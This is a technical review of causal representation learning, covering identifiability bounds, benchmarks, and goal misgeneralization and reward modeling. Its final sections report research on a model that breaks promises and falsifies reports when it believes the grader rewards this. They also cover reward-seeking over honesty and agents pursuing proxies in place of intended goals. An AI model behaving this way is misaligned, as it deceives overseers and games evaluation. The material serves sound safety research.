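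The bound depends on intervention strength through the size of the score differences. If every intervention changed the scores by half as much and the estimator's constants stayed the same, the bound would rise sixteenfold. Making a single intervention much stronger does not help, because the bound also grows with the largest score difference.

In the same simulations, which used about 300 to 100,000 samples, the share of correct graphs fell as the error in the estimated scores grew. Acartürk and colleagues attribute this to their algorithm being sensitive to mistakes in estimating ranks. The fourth power comes from their score estimator, which they chose because it was the only one they knew with a finite-sample guarantee. For Gaussian variables, the learner can compute the scores from precision matrices, whose errors shrink faster.

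Lee and colleagues prove a faster rate for their design with about log d environments, each of which fixes several latent variables. Let n be the total number of samples, p the number of observed variables and r the largest number of latent variables that stay free in any environment. If the mixing is well conditioned, the typical error in a column of the mixing matrix is at most a constant times

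√(r log(pn)/n).

Here, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. To recover the whole graph, the weakest arrow's strength must be at least on the order of d√(log(pn)/n), where d is the number of latent variables, p the number of observed variables and n the number of samples. Doubling the number of latent variables therefore also requires about four times as many samples. The required sample size grows only roughly logarithmically with the number of observed variables, which suits gene data with thousands of measurements per cell.

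A mixing matrix is badly conditioned if different combinations of latent variables have nearly the same effect on the observations, as when two processes in a cell act on almost the same genes. The full bound for the graph contains the cube of λ⁺/λ⁻, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero variance of the observations in any direction. If this ratio doubles, the weakest detectable arrow becomes eight times as strong, and detecting arrows as weak as before takes 64 times as many samples.

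| | Acartürk and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | One soft intervention per latent variable | About log d environments with several do-interventions each |
| Samples needed to halve the error | 16 times as many | About 4 times as many |
| Effect of latent dimension on the graph | d⁴ times logarithms, and more through η* | d² times logarithms, if the conditioning stays the same |
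| Intervention strength | Weaker interventions raise the bound | Interventions must remove all variation in their targets |
| Conditioning of the mixing | Affects both bounds | Up to the third power of λ⁺/λ⁻ |

Do-interventions reveal much more than soft interventions under linear mixing, so the faster rate is not evidence that Lee and colleagues have the better algorithm for the same data. The main text of their paper contains no simulations, so the size of the constants in practice is unclear. A biologist could not use either result to decide how many cells to sequence. Both results also assume that the observations contain no measurement noise.

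### A light tunnel with known causes

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods on a physical system whose hidden variables they controlled. Their apparatus is a chamber with a light source at one end, two polarizing filters on rotating frames, a camera and several sensors. The latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. A computer sets all five, so the researchers can draw them from any causal model and intervene on any of them. The causal relations are therefore artificial, and the experiment tests only whether the methods work with a real mixing function.

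This mixing function is simple. Except where the image is overexposed, pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the brightness of the lights. The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that gets through even crossed filters. The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames form a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately. Different settings thus produce different images. A small neural network trained on 5,000 images with the correct settings attached predicted the settings of 500 new images with an R² of 0.976.

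The system's noise differs from that in most synthetic tests. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, and the camera adds its own errors. The angles of the filters affect how strongly these disturbances show in the image, so the noise is not independent of the latent variables. For comparison, Gamella and colleagues built a noise-free simulator that combines the physics of the sensors with a neural network that generates the images.

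The first method tested was the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, using 10,000 images from each of six environments: one observational and five that each shifted the mean of one variable. The second, CITRIS, learns from a time series and was trained on 80,000 steps. At each step, the computer either set one randomly chosen variable to a random value or let all five evolve by themselves. CITRIS also received the name of any variable the computer set.

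| Method | Measure | Ideal | Real data | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Mean correlation coefficient | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive | Errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | Average R² with the matching variable | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² with a different variable | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On the real images, the contrastive method returned very different graphs from five random starting points. CITRIS was given the target of every intervention, which removes an ambiguity from the mathematical problem, but it still failed, even on the simulator.

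The third method, by Yao and colleagues (2024), looks for the latent variables shared by several instruments' recordings of the same event. The camera's images depend on all five variables, while one group of sensors depends only on the three colours. From these two sources, the method recovered the colours fairly well, with a typical R² of 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. It did so even though different colours can produce similar sensor readings, a case the theory excludes.

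The other two pairs should have been easier because each combined the camera with a sensor that measures the shared variable, one filter's angle, almost directly. The method still failed, with typical scores of about 0.4. The network for the angle sensor worked, but the one for the images did not recover the angle. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image network on the correct answers, it reached an R² of 0.993.

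### What the tunnel failures have in common

Gamella and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, where the data violate a method's assumptions, from failures of optimization, where training does not find a solution that the data determine. They classify the contrastive method's failure as one of specification, since the method did well on the simulator and badly on the real images. They suggest that the method has to detect small changes in the latent distribution, which noise may hide. Changing the training settings did not help, and average scores on real images stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations.

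The simulator removes the noise but also smooths out some of the fine reflections that reveal the angles, so the simulated images differ from the real ones in more than noise. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the effect of noise more directly.

For the other two methods, Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of both kinds of failure and do not rule out a shortage of data. These methods also fail on data from the simulator, where, according to the paper, the mixing fits the assumptions. A violated assumption about the mixing cannot explain those failures, so optimization or sample size is the more likely cause.

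Bugs could explain such results, but Gamella and colleagues first reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers, used the original code where they could and consulted some of its developers. They departed from the original CITRIS procedure in one respect, by not selecting the final model with a measure that requires the true latent values, which practitioners would not have. Intermediate scores gave no sign that this change mattered. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, they published corrections that clarified that different settings do produce different images and fixed a statement about R², but did not change the main finding.

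*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses data from the same tunnel for a different task, predicting how the red light affects a sensor given the settings of the green and blue lights. The model receives the colours as inputs, so it does not have to discover them.

### Newer benchmarks

*CausalVerse*, whose low scores appear in the section on neural-network mixing, contains realistic images and videos but no data from real sensors. Methods did worse on the videos than on the images. Five time-series methods had mean correlation coefficients between 0.17 and 0.25 on two scenes, one of falling objects and one of a robot. By contrast, a network trained on the true latent values averaged 0.99 on the image scenes.

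Part of the gap comes from violated assumptions. One method needs at least 2m + 1 environments to recover m latent variables that change between environments, but the original scenes provided only four. When the benchmark's developers generated a new set of 40,040 images with enough environments, the method scored clearly higher.

Another test gave the learner wrong information about which environment an image belongs to. The R² of the same method fell to −6.8, which is far worse than always guessing the average. Using images from only one environment hurt performance much less. The theorems on hidden targets still assume that the learner can sort the data by environment, and this test suggests that sorting mistakes can be worse than having too little variation.

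*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the causal constraint fixed on *CausalVerse* data and changes only the task that the network learns alongside it. In one comparison, the correlation score was 0.36 when the network learned to match related observations and 0.16 when it learned to sort observations into clusters. In another, the scores were 0.62 and 0.48. The choice of task can therefore change recovery considerably, even though most identifiability theorems do not include it.

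### Cells with labelled genes

In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists use CRISPR to alter chosen genes and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. They know which gene they altered, but if the latent variables are programs (groups of genes that act together), they can't tell from the label which program changed or whether only one did. Several genes may also act on the same program. In the terms used for the theorems, the environments are labeled but their latent targets are unknown.

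*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) considers a polynomial mixing and environments that each apply a soft intervention to one latent variable. If the effects of an intervention cannot cancel out when variables are combined linearly, the data determine which interventions share a target and which targets are ancestors of others. Under a further condition, the data also determine the exact graph. The individual latent variables remain ambiguous, as they usually do under soft interventions.

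The paper applies an autoencoder based on this theory to 8,907 unaltered cells and 99,590 cells in which CRISPR had activated one or two of 105 genes. Each cell is represented by the activity levels of 5,000 genes. One part of the network maps each gene label to a latent target and the size of the shift applied to it. The rest of the network turns unaltered cells into simulated altered ones, and training compares their distribution with that of the real altered cells.

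The model has 105 latent variables, one for each targeted gene. It was trained only on cells with a single altered gene. The test data are all 112 datasets with two altered genes, plus 96 cells from each of the 14 largest single-gene datasets. For single genes, the simulated cells resembled the held-out real ones in a two-dimensional plot.

The theorem probably does not fully cover this application. It requires at least as many observed variables as the mixing polynomial has terms, not counting the constant. With 105 latent variables, a degree-2 polynomial has 5,670 such terms, more than the 5,000 measured genes, so the theorem could apply here only if the mixing were linear.

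Successful prediction would not show that the model had found the true programs either. The paper proves that a learner can predict combined interventions on different targets without recovering the individual latent variables. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* shows that the scores of the observed data are enough to predict unseen combinations of single-node interventions, without any latent model. Predicting the effect of altering two genes is useful to biologists, but it is a weak test of latent recovery. The survival associations in the KRAS analysis were a weak test for the same reason.

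Two papers from 2026 adapt their goal to the available data. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that in real datasets only a small share of genes is perturbed, so the usual requirement of an intervention on every latent variable is rarely met. It therefore aims to separate the factors that respond to the perturbations from those that do not. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) makes a similar division and tests it on synthetic images, where the true factors are known. The R² was 0.96 for one group of factors and above 0.99 for the other.

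These scores show that the learned representation contains nearly all the information about the factors. But a representation that mixes the factors could also score well, because the test allows a flexible function to combine the learned variables. The image results don't establish that the method finds real programs in cells. For cells, the paper tests only the method's predictions for unseen perturbations.

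### Wrong assumptions or immature training

Better software will not make the methods reliable if the theorems' assumptions are false for real data, but if the problem is immature training, the existing theory may already be enough for some applications. Gamella and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They consider the theory quite advanced in many respects and argue that researchers have put too little effort into robust, reproducible implementations.

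The best evidence that wrong assumptions cause poor results is the drop in the contrastive method's score when real images replaced simulated ones. The method's theorem allows only independent additive noise, and the tunnel's noise is neither. The improvement on *CausalVerse* with enough environments also supports this explanation. Most cell datasets violate the requirement that every latent variable be an intervention target.

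The clearest case of immature training is the failure to recover the filter angles. The images contain the angles, the network can compute them, and a second sensor supplies them almost directly, yet the trained network does not recover them even without noise. Another example is the contrastive network, described in the section on neural-network mixing, that learned absolute values. Gamella and colleagues also found that the contrastive method failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean. In theory, a nonzero mean makes no difference because the mixing function can absorb a constant shift.

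The high scores of networks trained on the true latent values show that each image contains those values, but not that unlabelled images from a few environments are enough to determine them.

Too little data could also explain some of the failures. The bounds for linear mixing allow the required number of samples to grow very quickly with the latent dimension, and there are no comparable bounds for noisy nonlinear mixing. The 10,000 images per environment that were enough on the simulator may be too few when noise hides most of the change. The light tunnel could help settle this because it can produce more images on demand. If the contrastive method's score rose steadily with the number of real images, the problem would be sample size. If the score levelled off near 0.3 while simulated images with simple additive noise still gave good results, the more likely cause would be that the real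 noise depends on the latent variables.

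## Telling a goal feature from its proxy

Recovering every latent variable in a scene would not show which of them a trained system acts on. The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system (the agent) by rewarding its actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

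This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin.

An agent can get a decent score by following a proxy instead of the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the trained agent kept moving right past coins it had missed. According to the paper, it is plausible that the trained agent's small advantage came only from avoiding monsters and lava.

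### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, replicated the failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the training levels was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere too.

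In a harder case, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped only gradually, and the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

The proxy doesn't have to match the goal exactly. In another maze from the same paper, the agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

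*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why training may not correct an agent that pursues a proxy if the proxy and the goal rarely differ in the training levels. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still earn much less than the best possible reward. If rewards are scaled so that no level gives more than 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the proxy falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it can produce any agent whose average reward is within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce the proxy-seeking agent, which then fails wherever distinguishing levels are common.

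One remedy is to let an adversary choose training levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of those levels. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε under any distribution of the available levels. Nobody has to know the proxy in advance, but the simulator must be able to produce levels that distinguish it from the goal, and the reward must be correct in those levels. In grid-world experiments, current versions of this method resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly drawn levels, though they still sometimes failed.

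The order of training also affects which features an agent values. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek an object of a certain colour and shape, then retrained copies of them on a different object. When the agents later had to choose between pairs of objects, they still valued features of the first object, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned much less about the second object's other feature. Identifiability theorems treat environments as an unordered collection, so they cannot account for such order effects.

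The training data also don't determine which of two tied features an agent will adopt. In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

### Two latent variables and three questions

Two latent variables are enough to describe the CoinRun case. The position of the coin is the goal feature, and the position of the level's end is the proxy. The game places the coin relative to the end, so the causal arrow runs from the proxy to the goal feature.

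1. Can a learner recover both positions from the images?
2. Which of the two does the reward depend on?
3. Which of the two does the trained agent pursue?

The identifiability theorems address only the first question. Reward data can help with the second. The third is about the agent, and in CoinRun the answer differed between the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, and its actor, which chooses the moves. The reward depended on the coin, but Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the wall permeable, the actor kept going right, through the wall and away from the positions the critic valued most, in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. They conclude that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values.

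### What interventions settle without rewards

The identifiability papers do not discuss goals and proxies in this sense. The conclusions below are inferences from their theorems.

None of the theorems apply to the original game, because they require the latent variables to vary separately, at least a little, and the coin and the end of the level always have the same position. A single number is enough to draw both, so you can't tell from the images that there are two variables. Generating 100,000 levels doesn't help, because the coin is at the end of every one.

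Now loosen the rule, so that the coin is usually near the end but not exactly there:

goal = a · proxy + ε.

Suppose the designer adds environments with longer and shorter levels. These intervene only on the proxy, so under linear mixing a rival model that replaces the goal with goal + c · proxy, for any number c, still fits every environment. Goal plus proxy can therefore be mistaken for the goal, as in the earlier numerical example. Half that sum is the average of the two positions, which is almost the same as the coin's position when the coin is near the end of the level. The error matters once the two positions separate. If the coin is at 2 and the end at 10, the average is 6, and a system that steered by it would stop halfway between them.

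Adding a perfect intervention on the goal, which places the coin without regard to the end, rules out this mixture.

With soft interventions, whether the recovered goal can contain the proxy depends on which causes the other. If the proxy causes the goal, the recovered goal may still contain it, because the end is a surrounding parent of the coin's position. If the goal causes the proxy, the recovered goal cannot contain the proxy. For example, suppose answers to a question tend to be longer because they are more thorough. The learner can then recover thoroughness without any length mixed in, although the recovered length may contain thoroughness.

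Under the theorems that limit the ambiguity to surrounding parents, the ambiguity also excludes an upstream proxy if the goal directly causes a third variable that the proxy does not directly cause.

With hidden or coupled targets, the recovered variables are unlabeled, so the designer needs other information to identify the intended one. For example, a designer who knows that the second environment moved only the coin can look for the variable whose mechanism changed there.

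### What reward labels add

Rewards can also supply the missing name, and they make the problem much easier because they label what an agent in training has just observed. The learner in the earlier theorems had no such labels. The following calculation applies ordinary regression to the linear model. It is again an inference, not a theorem from the identifiability papers.

Assume linear mixing, as many observed as latent variables, and a reward proportional to the goal:

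R = b · goal + noise.

The goal is a weighted sum of the observed variables, goal = h · X, so R = b(h · X) + noise. With enough data, a regression of R on X gives the weights bh, which determine the goal up to scale. The covariance matrix of X only needs to be invertible, which it is if no latent variable is an exact linear combination of the others. In the earlier numerical example, if the reward equals the effect, regression on the observational data alone gives the correct weights, 1/2 and 1.

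One environment is therefore enough, without any intervention and however many proxies there are. A strong correlation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the goal and a single proxy have a correlation of 0.99, the regression needs about 50 times as many samples as it would if they were independent. However, the labels recover only the goal, not the other latent variables or the graph.

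If the goal and proxy are perfectly correlated, as when the coin is always at the end, b · goal and b · proxy give the same reward, and any weights on the two that add up to b predict it equally well. More data from the same environment doesn't help. One environment without this perfect correlation can be enough if it comes with reward labels, because the regression can then use that environment alone. This doesn't require a record of which variables the environment changed.

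Langosco and colleagues compare this ambiguity to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Some rewards, such as one reward and its double, always favour the same behaviour, so confusing them is as harmless here as not knowing the units of a latent variable. The CoinRun problem involves rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well but differ in situations that never came up.

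The regression relies heavily on linearity. A flexible network can fit the rewards where it has seen examples and predict any reward elsewhere. If coins vary only within a few steps of the end, the labels determine the reward for those levels but not for a level with the coin at the start. The success with coins in the rightmost 20 percent therefore also depended on how the network generalized.

The observations must also be free of noise. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, analyse a linear model in which the goal causes the proxy and the learner sees a noisy measurement of each. The proxy's measurement then carries real information about the goal, so the best predictor uses it. If all the strengths and variances are 1, their equations give these weights:

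| Share of training data in which an intervention sets the proxy independently | Weight on the goal's measurement | Weight on the proxy's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Half | 7/15 | 2/15 |
| All | 1/2 | 0 |

The weight on the proxy disappears only if every training example comes from the intervention or the goal is measured without noise. Mixing in some tie-breaking data reduces this weight, but ordinary training does not push it to zero.

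### Training with a known intervention

Sreekumar and Boddeti therefore use the fact that an intervention that sets the proxy at random makes it independent of the goal. The learned features for the two should also be independent in those examples. Their method, RepLIn, penalizes any statistical dependence between the features, but only on interventional data. A second term encourages each feature to depend on its own label, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by learning features that contain nothing relevant.

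In the linear model, the independence requirement leaves two useful solutions. In one, each feature uses its own variable's measurement. In the other, the features are swapped, so the goal's feature uses only the proxy's measurement and the proxy's feature uses only the goal's. The labels resolve this ambiguity of order if there is enough interventional data, because the swapped solution then predicts them worse. In the example with strengths and variances of 1, it is enough for one third of the data to be interventional.

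The main test used points arranged like a windmill. One binary variable, A, determined which blade a point lay on, and another, B, determined its distance from the centre. In the observational data B always equalled A, while the intervention set B by a fair coin toss. The shape of the blades made A harder to infer than B. With 39,600 observational and 400 interventional examples, a standard network mostly learned B, so it predicted A correctly in 99.97 percent of observational cases but only 58.56 percent of interventional ones.

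The next table shows accuracy for A on interventional data, averaged over five runs. Balanced sampling gives the interventional examples as much weight in training as the observational ones.

| Share of interventional training data | Standard training | Balanced sampling | RepLIn with balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 87.9% |
| 1% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 78.4% |

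The first row is the most informative because the data are enough to identify which variable is which, yet standard training still relies partly on the easier one. Half the examples distinguish the two variables, every label is correct, and each point determines A. The reliance on the easier variable is therefore a limit of training, and knowing the target of the intervention helps to overcome it.

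RepLIn also helped on photographs of faces, selected so that smiling and gender were related in the observational data. In examples that the standard network got wrong, it had used hair and hats to predict whether a person was smiling, while RepLIn used the mouth. In a test with five latent variables, however, RepLIn had no clear advantage when 10 percent or less of the data was interventional. The method also requires knowing which variable each intervention changed and what that variable's causes are.

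### Reward models and edited answers

Chatbot developers face a similar problem one step earlier, because the reward itself comes from a trained model. This reward model learns from human comparisons of two answers, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. If people tended to prefer longer answers in those comparisons, the reward model may learn to score length instead of quality.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Each rewrite is roughly a single-node intervention whose known target is a goal feature, and nobody has to name the proxies.

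Rewriting an answer can change its length as well as its accuracy, so these pairs do not remove every proxy. Crome therefore also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer addresses the new question, so this trains the reward model to ignore their differences in length and style.

A theorem supports the first step under idealized conditions. It shows that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of proxies if the features are binary, the reward depends on a few of the relevant features and their products, each edit changes exactly one relevant feature, and no relevant feature affects a proxy. The last condition excludes the case in which making an answer more thorough also makes it longer. Tie pairs are needed for that case, but no theorem supports their use there.

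On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a version of Crome built on Gemma-2-9B chose the better answer 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent for ordinary training and 82.5 percent for an earlier robust method. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8 percent on altered inputs, only slightly less than the earlier method's 21.5 percent, so a good part of its advantage came from judging answers better in general.

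*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses identifiability theory directly. It assumes that environments change only the spurious features and that the relation between the relevant features and the reward stays fixed. Its identifiability theorem requires the learned representation to have the same distribution in every environment.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) does not need named proxies if there are several human annotators. Suppose that one annotator's scores depend on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5. If the reward is linear and there is enough variation, the learner can recover the shared features, 3 and 4, as a group. These are the intended features only if every annotator uses all the intended features and no proxy influences every annotator. If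 all the annotators prefer long answers, for example, the learner cannot distinguish length from an intended feature. Differences between annotators have the same role here as differences between environments in the earlier theorems, and a bias shared by all annotators is like a mechanism that no environment changes.

### When the proxy is the grader

Reward labels identify whatever the reward depends on. If a grader assigns the reward, they identify the grader's judgement, which may differ from what the developers want.

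*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. The developers want honest answers, but the system could instead learn to give answers that evaluators would judge true. If the evaluations are always correct during training, the two policies earn the same rewards. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In the terms used above, honesty and approval are perfectly tied. Breaking the tie would take examples in which the evaluators are wrong but true answers are still rewarded, and the developers cannot base rewards on facts they do not have.

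Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to break such a tie after training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they train two copies of a language model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whether the model follows the grader's preferences or those of the users or developers.

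Changing only the belief about the grader did not work, because a model may infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, changing both beliefs. Setting the two beliefs in opposite directions at the same time prevents this. This is a multi-node intervention with known targets, as in the earlier sections, but the variables are a model's beliefs, and documents may not change them as precisely as the theorems assume.

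The researchers applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
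|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was thus honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. In 14 programming tests that were only about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the models' average tendency to side with the grader also grew during training. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

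Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, but had trouble with the model trained to please users. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks when an outside group trained it. On short tasks, this model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

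The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents could also have side effects beyond the intended beliefs. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since the model might not have absorbed the documents. But these problems do not easily explain why the gap between the two copies was so much larger late in training, and the several alternative explanations the paper checked did not account for the growth in the style tests.

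These results also show the limits of varied training. Moving the coin works because an agent that runs to the end then loses reward. But a model that correctly predicts the grader loses no reward in any environment, because the same grader assigns the reward in every one.

### Designed interventions as a remedy

Designers who control the environment have good reason to intervene deliberately. They know what they changed, so they can name the variables. They also only need to separate the goal from the proxies that matter, not recover the whole latent model. Reward labels further reduce the number of environments needed, to one in the linear case. In CoinRun, changing just 2 percent of the levels made a large difference.

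Designers may not know the relevant latent variables, and they cannot deliberately separate the goal from a proxy they have not thought of. Several of the methods partly avoid this problem. The adversary of Abdel Sadek and colleagues searches for levels with high regret and needs no list of proxies, Crome edits only the features that should matter, and a regression on reward labels separates the goal from any number of unnamed proxies. But someone still has to choose the simulator's possible levels for the first, the list of qualities for the second and the data for the third. If a proxy always varies with the goal in that material, none of these methods can detect it.

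Many features are also hard to change one at a time. Srivastava and colleagues note that even a paraphrase meant to alter only an answer's style may alter its content. But single-node interventions are not always necessary. Under linear mixing, environments that change several variables at once can identify all of them if the combinations differ enough. Reward labels weaken the requirement further, so that all the variables may change together as long as the goal is not an exact combination of the others. The theorems guarantee less for soft interventions when the proxy is upstream of the goal, because imprecise edits can leave the proxy in the recovered goal.

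The most serious objection is that recovering a feature does not make a policy pursue it. The CoinRun actor did not follow its critic, Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences through new training, and a reward-seeking model can accurately represent what its developers want and still do what the grader rewards. For ordinary proxies, a partial answer is that an environment that separates the proxy from the goal also reduces the reward for pursuing the proxy. The theorem about worst-case regret makes this precise, but assumes that training comes close to the optimum and that the reward is correct.

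More feedback on behaviour cannot distinguish the intended goal from a proxy such as the grader's approval. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals or favour honest agents for reasons other than capability. Nor does it rule out testing a policy after training by changing what it believes about the grader and observing what it does. Such a test can reveal that the policy has the wrong goal, but removing that goal would require another method. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what the grader rewards.
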